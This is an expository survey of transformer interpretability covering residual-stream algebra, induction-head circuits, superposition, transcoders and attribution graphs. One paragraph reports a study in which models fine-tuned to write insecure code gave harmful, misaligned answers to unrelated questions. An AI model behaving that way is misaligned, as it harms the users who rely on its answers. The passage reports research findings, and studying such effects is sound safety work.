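# Residual-stream circuits and sudden changes in the behaviour of transformers

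## Transformers, circuits and sudden changes in behaviour

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training to improve the predictions. People design that procedure, but they do not choose the rules that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules from the network's weights and internal activity.

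Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, with one such vector for each token of text. Because the contributions add, researchers can examine what each part of the model supplied and look for circuits, small groups of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. People who train and test language models have also noticed that behaviour can change abruptly. A model may lack a skill for a long stretch of training and then acquire it within a short one, or a model that gave harmless answers may give harmful ones after some narrow extra training. A new circuit may lie behind the new behaviour, and in some small models researchers have come close to showing this. The link is less well established in large models, partly because "abrupt change" covers several different events.

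### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

In the prompt "A B C A ?", each letter stands for a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the question mark is the blank to fill. Someone who spots the pattern will guess B, because B followed A the first time. The transformers discussed here are decoder-only, which means they predict the next token at every position using only that position and earlier ones.

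The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. Leaving aside information about position, the two As start out with identical vectors. These vectors are the initial contents of the residual stream, and each layer then adds to them in two steps, one by attention and one by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

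$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big), \qquad h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Here $h_0$ holds the embeddings, so the stream at any depth is the original embeddings plus everything that earlier parts have added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of the stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to it without interfering with each other's output. Because layers add to the stream, researchers can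 also expand the whole model into a sum of paths from input to output. Layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each read, complicates this. It leaves the sum intact but changes how strongly each contribution affects later computation.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens' residual streams into the current token's. At the final A of the prompt, the head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. The softmax function turns the resulting match scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the final A. A layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

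Information about the earlier B can reach the final A only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. At best, such a model can learn how often each token follows A in general, as "Obama" often follows "Barack", so it makes the same prediction after A in every text.

The MLP layer, by contrast, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix:

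$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{MLP}} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The intermediate vector is typically much longer than the stream, often four times as long. Barez and colleagues write that, roughly, attention moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the second A into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If B and C are the only serious candidates and their logits are equal, each gets 50%. If B's logit is higher by 1, B gets 73%. A difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it more than 99%.

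Training reduces the loss, which for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.69 for 50%, and about 0.11 for 90%. Engineers watch the average loss over a huge number of tokens (billions, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022)), so a large improvement on one kind of prediction may barely change the average. To see what changed, researchers examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

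### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually modelled as a direction in the residual stream. In the example, one such property at B could be "the token before this one was A". If $\phi$ is the feature's direction, the product $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues hold that a feature should be detectable and that changing it should also change the related behaviour. They add that some representations do not correspond to straight directions.

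A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are heads, MLP layers or features, and its edges are the flows of information between them. The best-known circuit for completing "A B C A ?" joins two attention heads in different layers. The later one is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The circuit is rule-like in the sense that its output depends on an abstract relation and not on which tokens fill it. The same parts should still give the right answer if other tokens replace A, B and C, whereas a stored association between "Barack" and "Obama" works only for those tokens.

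Researchers often look for rule-like circuits in the intermediate layers, between those that mainly process the input and those that mainly prepare the output. Some independent evidence supports this kind of division. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks where information about the next token lies in the stream, and finds a profile across depth that rises, levels off and falls. This information is present from the earliest layers, but in directions that the final matrix does not pick up. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares earlier intervention studies and concludes that changes built from the input context work best in early layers, while changes built from the predicted output work best in later ones. Neither result establishes a boundary that holds for every model.

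Finding a plausible circuit is only half the job, since many parts of a network are active at once and most may be irrelevant. The standard check is to interfere. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces the contribution with the one that the same part made on another input. With $M$ as some measure of the output, such as the logit of B minus the logit of C, the effect of a set of parts $S$ on input $x$ is

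$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activity. Suppose B leads C by 4 in the normal run and by 1 once an ablation has silenced a certain head. The head's effect is then 3. For a patch in the other direction, one can run the altered prompt "D B C A ?", in which the last A has no earlier match, and insert the head's output from the original prompt. If B regains its lead, that output carried what the altered prompt lacked.

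The same ablation can have different effects at different checkpoints. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports on a small transformer that had to pick the correct label from the two shown in its prompt, with five labels in all. The network first chose at random between the two, and then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output in the trained network lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads had helped reduce the loss earlier in training, which an analysis of only the final network would have missed.

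### Four kinds of abrupt change

A change is abrupt if it takes up a small part of the interval observed, so the word means little until one has named the interval and the measure. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts this formally. Let $M_s$ be a series of models indexed by a quantity $s$, such as size, training time, length of context or pressure from later training. The ability under task condition $\lambda$ is

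$$A_s(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\lambda}\big[m(M_s,x,y)\big],$$

the average score on questions drawn from $\mathcal{D}_\lambda$ under a scoring rule $m$. Change the questions or the scoring rule and the curve may lose its jump, or gain one. Four choices of $s$ matter here, and they call for different explanations.

Induction heads are the classic example of a sudden change during training. According to Barez and colleagues, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using the text in the prompt to improve at a task without any change to the weights. The overall loss showed only a small bump. Each model went through this change itself, and its checkpoints record it.

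**Between models of different size.** *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three-digit addition as an example, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters (weights), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. These models are separate networks, so the jump is between models rather than inside any one of them.

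The scoring rule may also have produced the sudden jump. Suppose that every answer had three digits and a model got each digit right independently. Then 1%, 8% and 80% of answers correct would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Model size only doubles in the first step but grows more than thirteenfold in the second, so the digit score rises at a fairly even pace per doubling, if anything slightly slower at the end. Real errors are not independent, so this does not prove that addition improved smoothly, but it does show that three points under an all-or-nothing score are weak evidence of a sudden change. The scoring rule does not explain every case, since the survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where scores that give partial credit also jump.

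Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. These figures measure the size of the change but not whether it was sudden, which would require measurements during fine-tuning.

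Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, computed a score after every update on ten hand-picked sentences in which the right word has a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". The score combines the model's probabilities with the overlap between the words' embeddings, and on some sentences most of its change happened in one update. The jumps persisted under a fine-tuning method that left the embeddings unchanged, so they conclude that the discontinuity lies in the softmax at the output. This rules out a jump in the embeddings themselves, but it does not quite rule out a fast change in the vector that reaches the output, which fine-tuning could still alter.

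**Within one run of a finished model**, the weights are fixed, but the depth in the network and the amount of text processed vary. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words produced by a random walk between neighbours. After enough of the walk, the model's internal vectors for the words rearranged themselves to match the grid, and the probability it gave to permitted next words began to rise quickly. No circuit can have formed in the weights during the run, so whatever made the change possible was already there, and the context activated it.

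### When behaviour and internals part ways

A sudden change in a model's behaviour is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Barez and colleagues stress that the two need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. Their main example is grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen cases only long after it has memorised its training examples.

Converting logits to probabilities can by itself make a steady internal change produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the logit of B starts 5 below that of C and gains 0.001 on it with every training step, again with no other serious candidates. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of B rises from under 1% to over 99%. More than three quarters of that rise happens in the middle 4,000 steps, and the model's first choice switches from C to B in a single step. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the internal and behavioural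 changes also differed in timing, as the word vectors came closest to the grid shortly before accuracy began to rise sharply.

A model's internals can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues cite work in which an algorithm persisted during training while the components that carried it out were replaced. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore become outdated even though the model keeps the skill.

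### Four tests of an explanation

Zhao treats a sharp curve as no more than a candidate for emergence. The stronger claim, mechanistic emergence, requires an internal mechanism that accounts for the ability and that differs in kind from whatever the model had before. Zhao proposes that evidence for it should include four things:

1. a low-dimensional feature or circuit that predicts the ability;
2. an ablation that removes the ability;
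3. a patch that restores it;
4. a reduced mathematical model that predicts the threshold at which it appears.

The first test is the easiest to pass by accident, because many quantities change together during training. Ablation and patching address this problem, but seldom cleanly. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Other pathways can partly compensate for an ablated component, so a weak effect does not prove that the component is irrelevant.

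Ablating a circuit in the finished model shows that the ability now depends on it, but not that the ability arose because the circuit formed. Barez and colleagues point out that showing this requires interfering with the circuit's formation. The second and third tests in the list therefore give the strongest evidence about abrupt change when researchers apply them during training as well as after it.

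The fourth test is the hardest. A model fitted to a jump that has already been observed will almost always put it in the right place. Barez and colleagues survey demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour, and nearly all of them are retrospective.

The same four tests apply to every kind of evidence on the subject, from algebra to fine-tuning studies, but no kind is equally suited to all of them. Algebra can identify a candidate circuit exactly but cannot show when training will produce it. Training records can show that an internal quantity changed before the behaviour did. The second and third tests require intervening on a model, and predicting a threshold requires a theory of learning, which usually applies to a network much simpler than the ones people use.

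## The algebra of the residual stream

Because the parts of a transformer communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, one can often work out from the weights alone which parts can affect which others. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a general method, which they developed on very small transformers with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They also ignored biases and layer normalisation. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

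### Two circuits in every head

Suppose one part writes to the stream through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later part reads from it through a matrix $W_I^2$. The later part then receives the earlier part's result multiplied by $W_I^2W_O^1$. This product is called a virtual weight. The model does not store it, but it acts like a direct connection between the two parts, even if twenty layers lie between them.

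The stream's individual coordinates, by contrast, have no meaning on their own. If we rotated the whole stream by a matrix $R$ and adjusted every reading and writing matrix to match, the numbers in the stream would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. The virtual weights would also stay the same, since $(W_IR^{\top})(RW_O)=W_IW_O$.

Attention heads fit this picture well. In most software, an attention layer stacks the results of its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, gives the same answer as a sum of separate outputs, so each head is an independent term. With $x_j$ as the stream at position $j$, the output of one head at position $i$ is

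$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx\big).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrix $A$ is unrelated to the token A in the example prompt. The head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. The matrix $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit and determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ belongs to the OV circuit and determines what the head copies and writes. Both products are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each maps through the head's 64 dimensions.

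One can study the two circuits separately by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run of an attention-only model, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax that set the patterns was the only nonlinear step. Researchers call this technique freezing the attention, and much later work depends on it.

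### From a bigram table to skip-trigrams

With no layers at all, the whole model is

$$T=W_UW_E,$$

where $W_E$ holds the embeddings and $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the logits. This is the model that can learn only how often one token follows another, so at best the product approximates a bigram table, with the logarithms of those frequencies as its entries. The same term appears in every larger transformer as the path that runs straight from embedding to output. There it has less to do, since it only needs to supply the pair statistics that other paths leave out.

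Adding one layer of heads gives

$$T=W_U\Big(I+\sum_hA^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)W_E=W_UW_E+\sum_hA^h\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A^h$ mixes information between positions while the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position. Multiplying out the brackets, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, gives the sum of paths from input to output. A model with 12 heads has 13 such paths.

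For each head $h$, the matrix $W_E^{\top}W_{QK}^hW_E$ contains a match score for every pairing of a current token with an earlier one. The matrix $W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$ shows how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely.

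Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, which means making a token that the head attends to more likely to come next. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this. The measure uses the eigenvalues of the OV matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They regard mostly positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because some tokens can still lower their own logits even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

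The two matrices also explain a strange kind of error. A head's output depends only on the token it attends to, so if one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that such errors are common in the weights.

A list of skip-trigrams does not fully describe a one-layer model, because a head's attention weights must sum to one and the effect of each skip-trigram therefore depends on the other tokens in the text. Suppose a head gives "keep" a score of 3 and nine other tokens a score of 0. "Keep" then gets 69% of the attention. Now replace one of the nine with a token that scores 8 and for which the OV circuit writes almost nothing. The share of "keep" falls below 1%, and the skip-trigram has almost no effect in that text, although its entries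 in both tables are the same as before. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the attention pattern depends on all the tokens present. A reader of the tables would have to know which tokens tend to occur together before saying what any one entry does.

The other obstacle is size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a database, where no step is mysterious but nobody can hold the whole thing in mind.

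### Composition in two layers

A second layer adds more than another dozen skip-trigram heads, because its heads read a stream to which the first layer has already written. A first-layer head can feed a second-layer head's query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or its value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends. V-composition changes what it moves, and two heads joined in this way behave like one new head. The full expansion of the logits is

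$$T=W_UW_E+\sum_{h\in H_1\cup H_2}A^h\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big)+\sum_{h_1,h_2}\big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\big).$$

The last sum contains the virtual attention heads. If both $h_1$ and $h_2$ attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. Every further layer multiplies the number of paths by 13, so ten layers would give about 138 billion. The expansion would still be exact, but it would have too many terms for anyone to read.

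Q- and K-composition act inside the attention patterns, so they do not appear as separate terms in this sum. They can be found by expanding the match score of a second-layer head in the same way, since the output of any first-layer head can appear on the query side, the key side, or both.

To see which of these connections a trained model uses, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of what one head writes another head reads. For K-composition, their score is

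$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ takes its place, and for V-composition $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. If $h_1$ writes only in directions that $h_2$ does not read, the score is 0. It can never exceed 1. Two random matrices would overlap somewhat by chance, so the authors subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape.

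The only significant composition shown in the original figure for the two-layer model was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. Most pairs of heads composed less than random matrices would.

This figure was later corrected because the software behind it had reordered the matrices in each product to save time. Reordering is harmless for eigenvalues but can change a Frobenius norm, even from 1 to 0. The software had accidentally measured whether a second-layer head's query came from the same subspace that the first-layer head wrote to, a match one would expect in induction heads. The corrected figure still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows some composition that the first version missed, mainly that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last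 several tokens.

Each of the 144 virtual heads might be negligible alone and yet matter in total, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tested the effect of removing them all together. The first run saved the model's attention patterns. The second kept those patterns frozen and withheld every head's output from the stream, leaving only the direct path, but saved the outputs. The third kept the patterns frozen and inserted the saved outputs, which restored the paths through one head but none through two. Comparing the losses showed that virtual heads made only a small difference. Because the patterns were frozen, this result is not evidence against Q- or K-composition.

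### An induction head by hand

The prompt "A B C A ?" shows what K-composition is good for. Take an idealised first-layer head that always attends to the token just before the current one and writes a record of it into the stream. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ holds two things,

$$x_j=e_{t_j}+p_{t_{j-1}},$$

where $e_{t_j}$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $p_{t_{j-1}}$ is the record of its predecessor. At position 2, for example, the stream contains "this is B" and "A came before".

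At the final A, the match score of a second-layer head for position $j$ expands into four terms:

$$x_4^{\top}W_{QK}x_j=e_{t_4}^{\top}W_{QK}e_{t_j}+e_{t_4}^{\top}W_{QK}p_{t_{j-1}}+p_{t_3}^{\top}W_{QK}e_{t_j}+p_{t_3}^{\top}W_{QK}p_{t_{j-1}}.$$

The term $e_{t_4}^{\top}W_{QK}p_{t_{j-1}}$ compares the current token with the predecessor of the token at position $j$. This is the K-composition term. Suppose the head has learned to make it equal to $\beta$ when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ, and that the other three terms are zero. Only position 2 has A as its predecessor, so its share of the attention is

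$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+3}.$$

| Position | Token | Predecessor on record | Score | Attention if β = 0 | Attention if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 2 | B | A | β | 25% | 94.8% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 25% | 1.7% |

The OV circuit then copies the tokens the head attends to. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5, then with $\beta=4$ the logit of B rises by 4.7, that of A by 0.2 and that of C by 0.1. If these are the only candidates and nothing else affects their logits, B gets a probability of 98%.

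Without the previous-token head, the records disappear, $\beta$ drops to 0, and the second-layer head spreads its attention evenly. It still copies, but B and C gain equally, and A gains twice as much because it occurs twice. The probability of B is 18%, lower than the one-in-three chance from guessing among them at random.

The previous-token head is just as useless without its partner. At the final A, it attends to position 3 and adds a record of C to the residual stream at the final A. The model makes its prediction from this position, but no information about B reaches it. At best, the record could help the model guess what usually follows the pair "C A". The score $\beta$ depends on how strongly one head writes the record and how strongly the other reads it, and is zero if either strength is zero. This affects how the two heads arise in training.

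The calculation also shows that this circuit needs at least two layers, because the record must already be in the stream at position 2 when the induction head computes its keys. A one-layer model can only imitate the circuit crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole word " Ralph" and then predict "alph", but such a head has to store the match between those particular tokens.

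Because this circuit is rule-like, it should work even on nonsense. In a test on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help, the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with this circuit. If a head matches identical tokens and copies what it finds, the eigenvalues of both its QK term and its OV matrix should be mostly positive, and the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both. When the text contains no earlier match, these heads attend to a special token at the start and do almost nothing.

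A score of 4 is enough for four positions but not for a long text. Among 1,000 positions, it would give the right one only 5% of the attention, and reaching 95% would require a score of nearly 10. A weak induction head might therefore work in short prompts but fail in long ones.

In models whose stream includes information about position, a different algorithm can produce the same behaviour. Some tasks that seem to need composition do not. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has not been repeated. It reports perfect accuracy for a single layer with two heads, one of which adds evidence while the other contrasts it. A model with two layers and one head in each did about as well as a larger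 one, and it relied mainly on query and key interactions between the layers. The behaviour alone would not be enough to tell which of these circuits a model had.

### What attention alone leaves out

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and path expansion stops at each of them. One can expand the input to an MLP neuron into paths, and the output of the last MLP layer has a linear effect on the logits. But the function between them is nonlinear, so the effect of two inputs together is not the sum of their separate effects. Elhage and colleagues called this the main weakness of their work. They added that less than the remaining third of a large model can be understood without MLPs, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

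Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. Most of it is a fixed linear operation that one can merge into the neighbouring weights. The rest divides the stream by a number that depends on its current size. This rescales all paths through a given layer equally, so it preserves their relative sizes, but it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

The third difficulty is superposition, in which a model may store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. There is pressure to do so because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses, but researchers can observe it directly in toy models.

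Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used a network that squeezes features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}Wx+b\big).$$

In one setting, the trained features formed pentagons, with five directions sharing a plane. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, which are 72 degrees away, and −0.81 to each of the other two. The five features are unrelated, so the weights between them are side effects of fitting five directions into two dimensions.

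This arrangement works as long as features are rarely active together. If one feature is active with strength 1 and the bias $b$ is −0.31, the network recovers it at 0.69 and correctly gives zero for the rest. But if two features 144 degrees apart are active at once, the network gives zero for both and 0.31 for the absent feature between them.

### From heads to features

If a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features, a circuit made of neurons will be hard to read. Researchers therefore tried to find the features first and then trace the connections between them. One tool for this is the transcoder, a substitute for an MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it uses a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something a person can name.

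Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ as the stream and $\hat y^{\ell}$ as the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$,

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

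JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which included only those the original model got right with at most 80% confidence. The transcoder for the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and its reconstruction error was about twice that of the 18-layer model's transcoder.

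Matching half of the model's predictions is not enough to explain its behaviour, so Ameisen and colleagues corrected the copy for each prompt they studied. They added back whatever the transcoder had failed to reconstruct, and they froze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The corrected copy gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Feature $s$ contributes $a_sw_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between them. These contributions form an attribution graph, which shows how features lead from the prompt to one particular output. Pruning the graph cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while keeping roughly 80% of the behaviour explained.

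For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel routes. One works out the last digit, partly through features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Others estimate the rough size of the sum. The routes combine near the output to produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. That is good evidence for separate routes, though the method did not predict the exact number. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

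The corrected copy must match the model's output, but it can compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both the copy and the real model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Hypotheses drawn from an attribution graph therefore still need to be tested by intervening on the original model. Other groups can now run such tests themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing the graphs on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

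Freezing attention also meant that the analysis could not explain why the model attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", which is the induction pattern in ordinary English. The attribution graph for this prompt includes the OV circuits but not the QK circuits, so it shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended there. The 2021 analysis of two-layer models had explained that step.

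*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by expanding match scores again, this time into features. A score is a product of the stream at two positions, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads used the same two-step arrangement as in the small models. One set carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it became a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and another set carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt".

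The basis for matching was different, however. The heads that linked "Aunt" to "Sally" scored highly because a first name followed a title, not simply because the tokens were adjacent. The heads that retrieved "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads (3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

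With "Aunt Mary Sue" as the name, the researchers found a match on "the token after Mary" alongside the match on names of aunts and uncles. So in at least one large model, the induction circuit combines an abstract rule with knowledge of what the tokens mean. The study covered only a few prompts and set aside information about position, so it doesn't show how much the rule and the knowledge each usually contribute.

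*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a related method that needs no transcoder. The method measures the covariance between a head's queries and keys when a chosen feature is present in both and when it is not, with everything else held constant. Subtracting one covariance from the other isolates the directions through which that feature affects attention.

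### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a claim that a model has acquired a rule covers every prompt to which the rule applies. To support such a claim from the weights, one would want the virtual weights between all features, because these are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues computed them and found many of the strongest connections baffling. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had large virtual weights to features that seemed unrelated to games.

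Olah and colleagues attribute such connections to superposition and call them interference weights. They trained two toy models on the same task from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were large in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the toy, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones could not separate them. Olah and colleagues say they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

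*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from a real language model. The model had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP, and no normalisation, so the path expansion was exact apart from the transcoder's error. Its 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The expansion gives every pair its own weight but adds no new ability. In the original model, all the pairs share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

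In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", although no single path ranks "E" first. The top-ranked continuation is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high.

The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage in practice because other paths lower the same logit.

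To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues used two measures. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes a weight, so harmful weights have negative values. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a token to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can be idle. Suppose two weights leave the same token. One has size 4 and points to a token with a probability of 0.01%, and the other has size 1 and points to a token with a probability of 30%. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights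 from "IN".

The largest weights were sensible and helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for a feature that responds to French word endings, they pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights stayed near the top. The sampled weights were all helpful only at the very highest levels of effectiveness.

Most virtual weights have very little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1. For comparison, the trained model's loss was about 4.9 nats lower than uniform guessing would give. Removing weights by size instead raised the loss much more at every level of removal.

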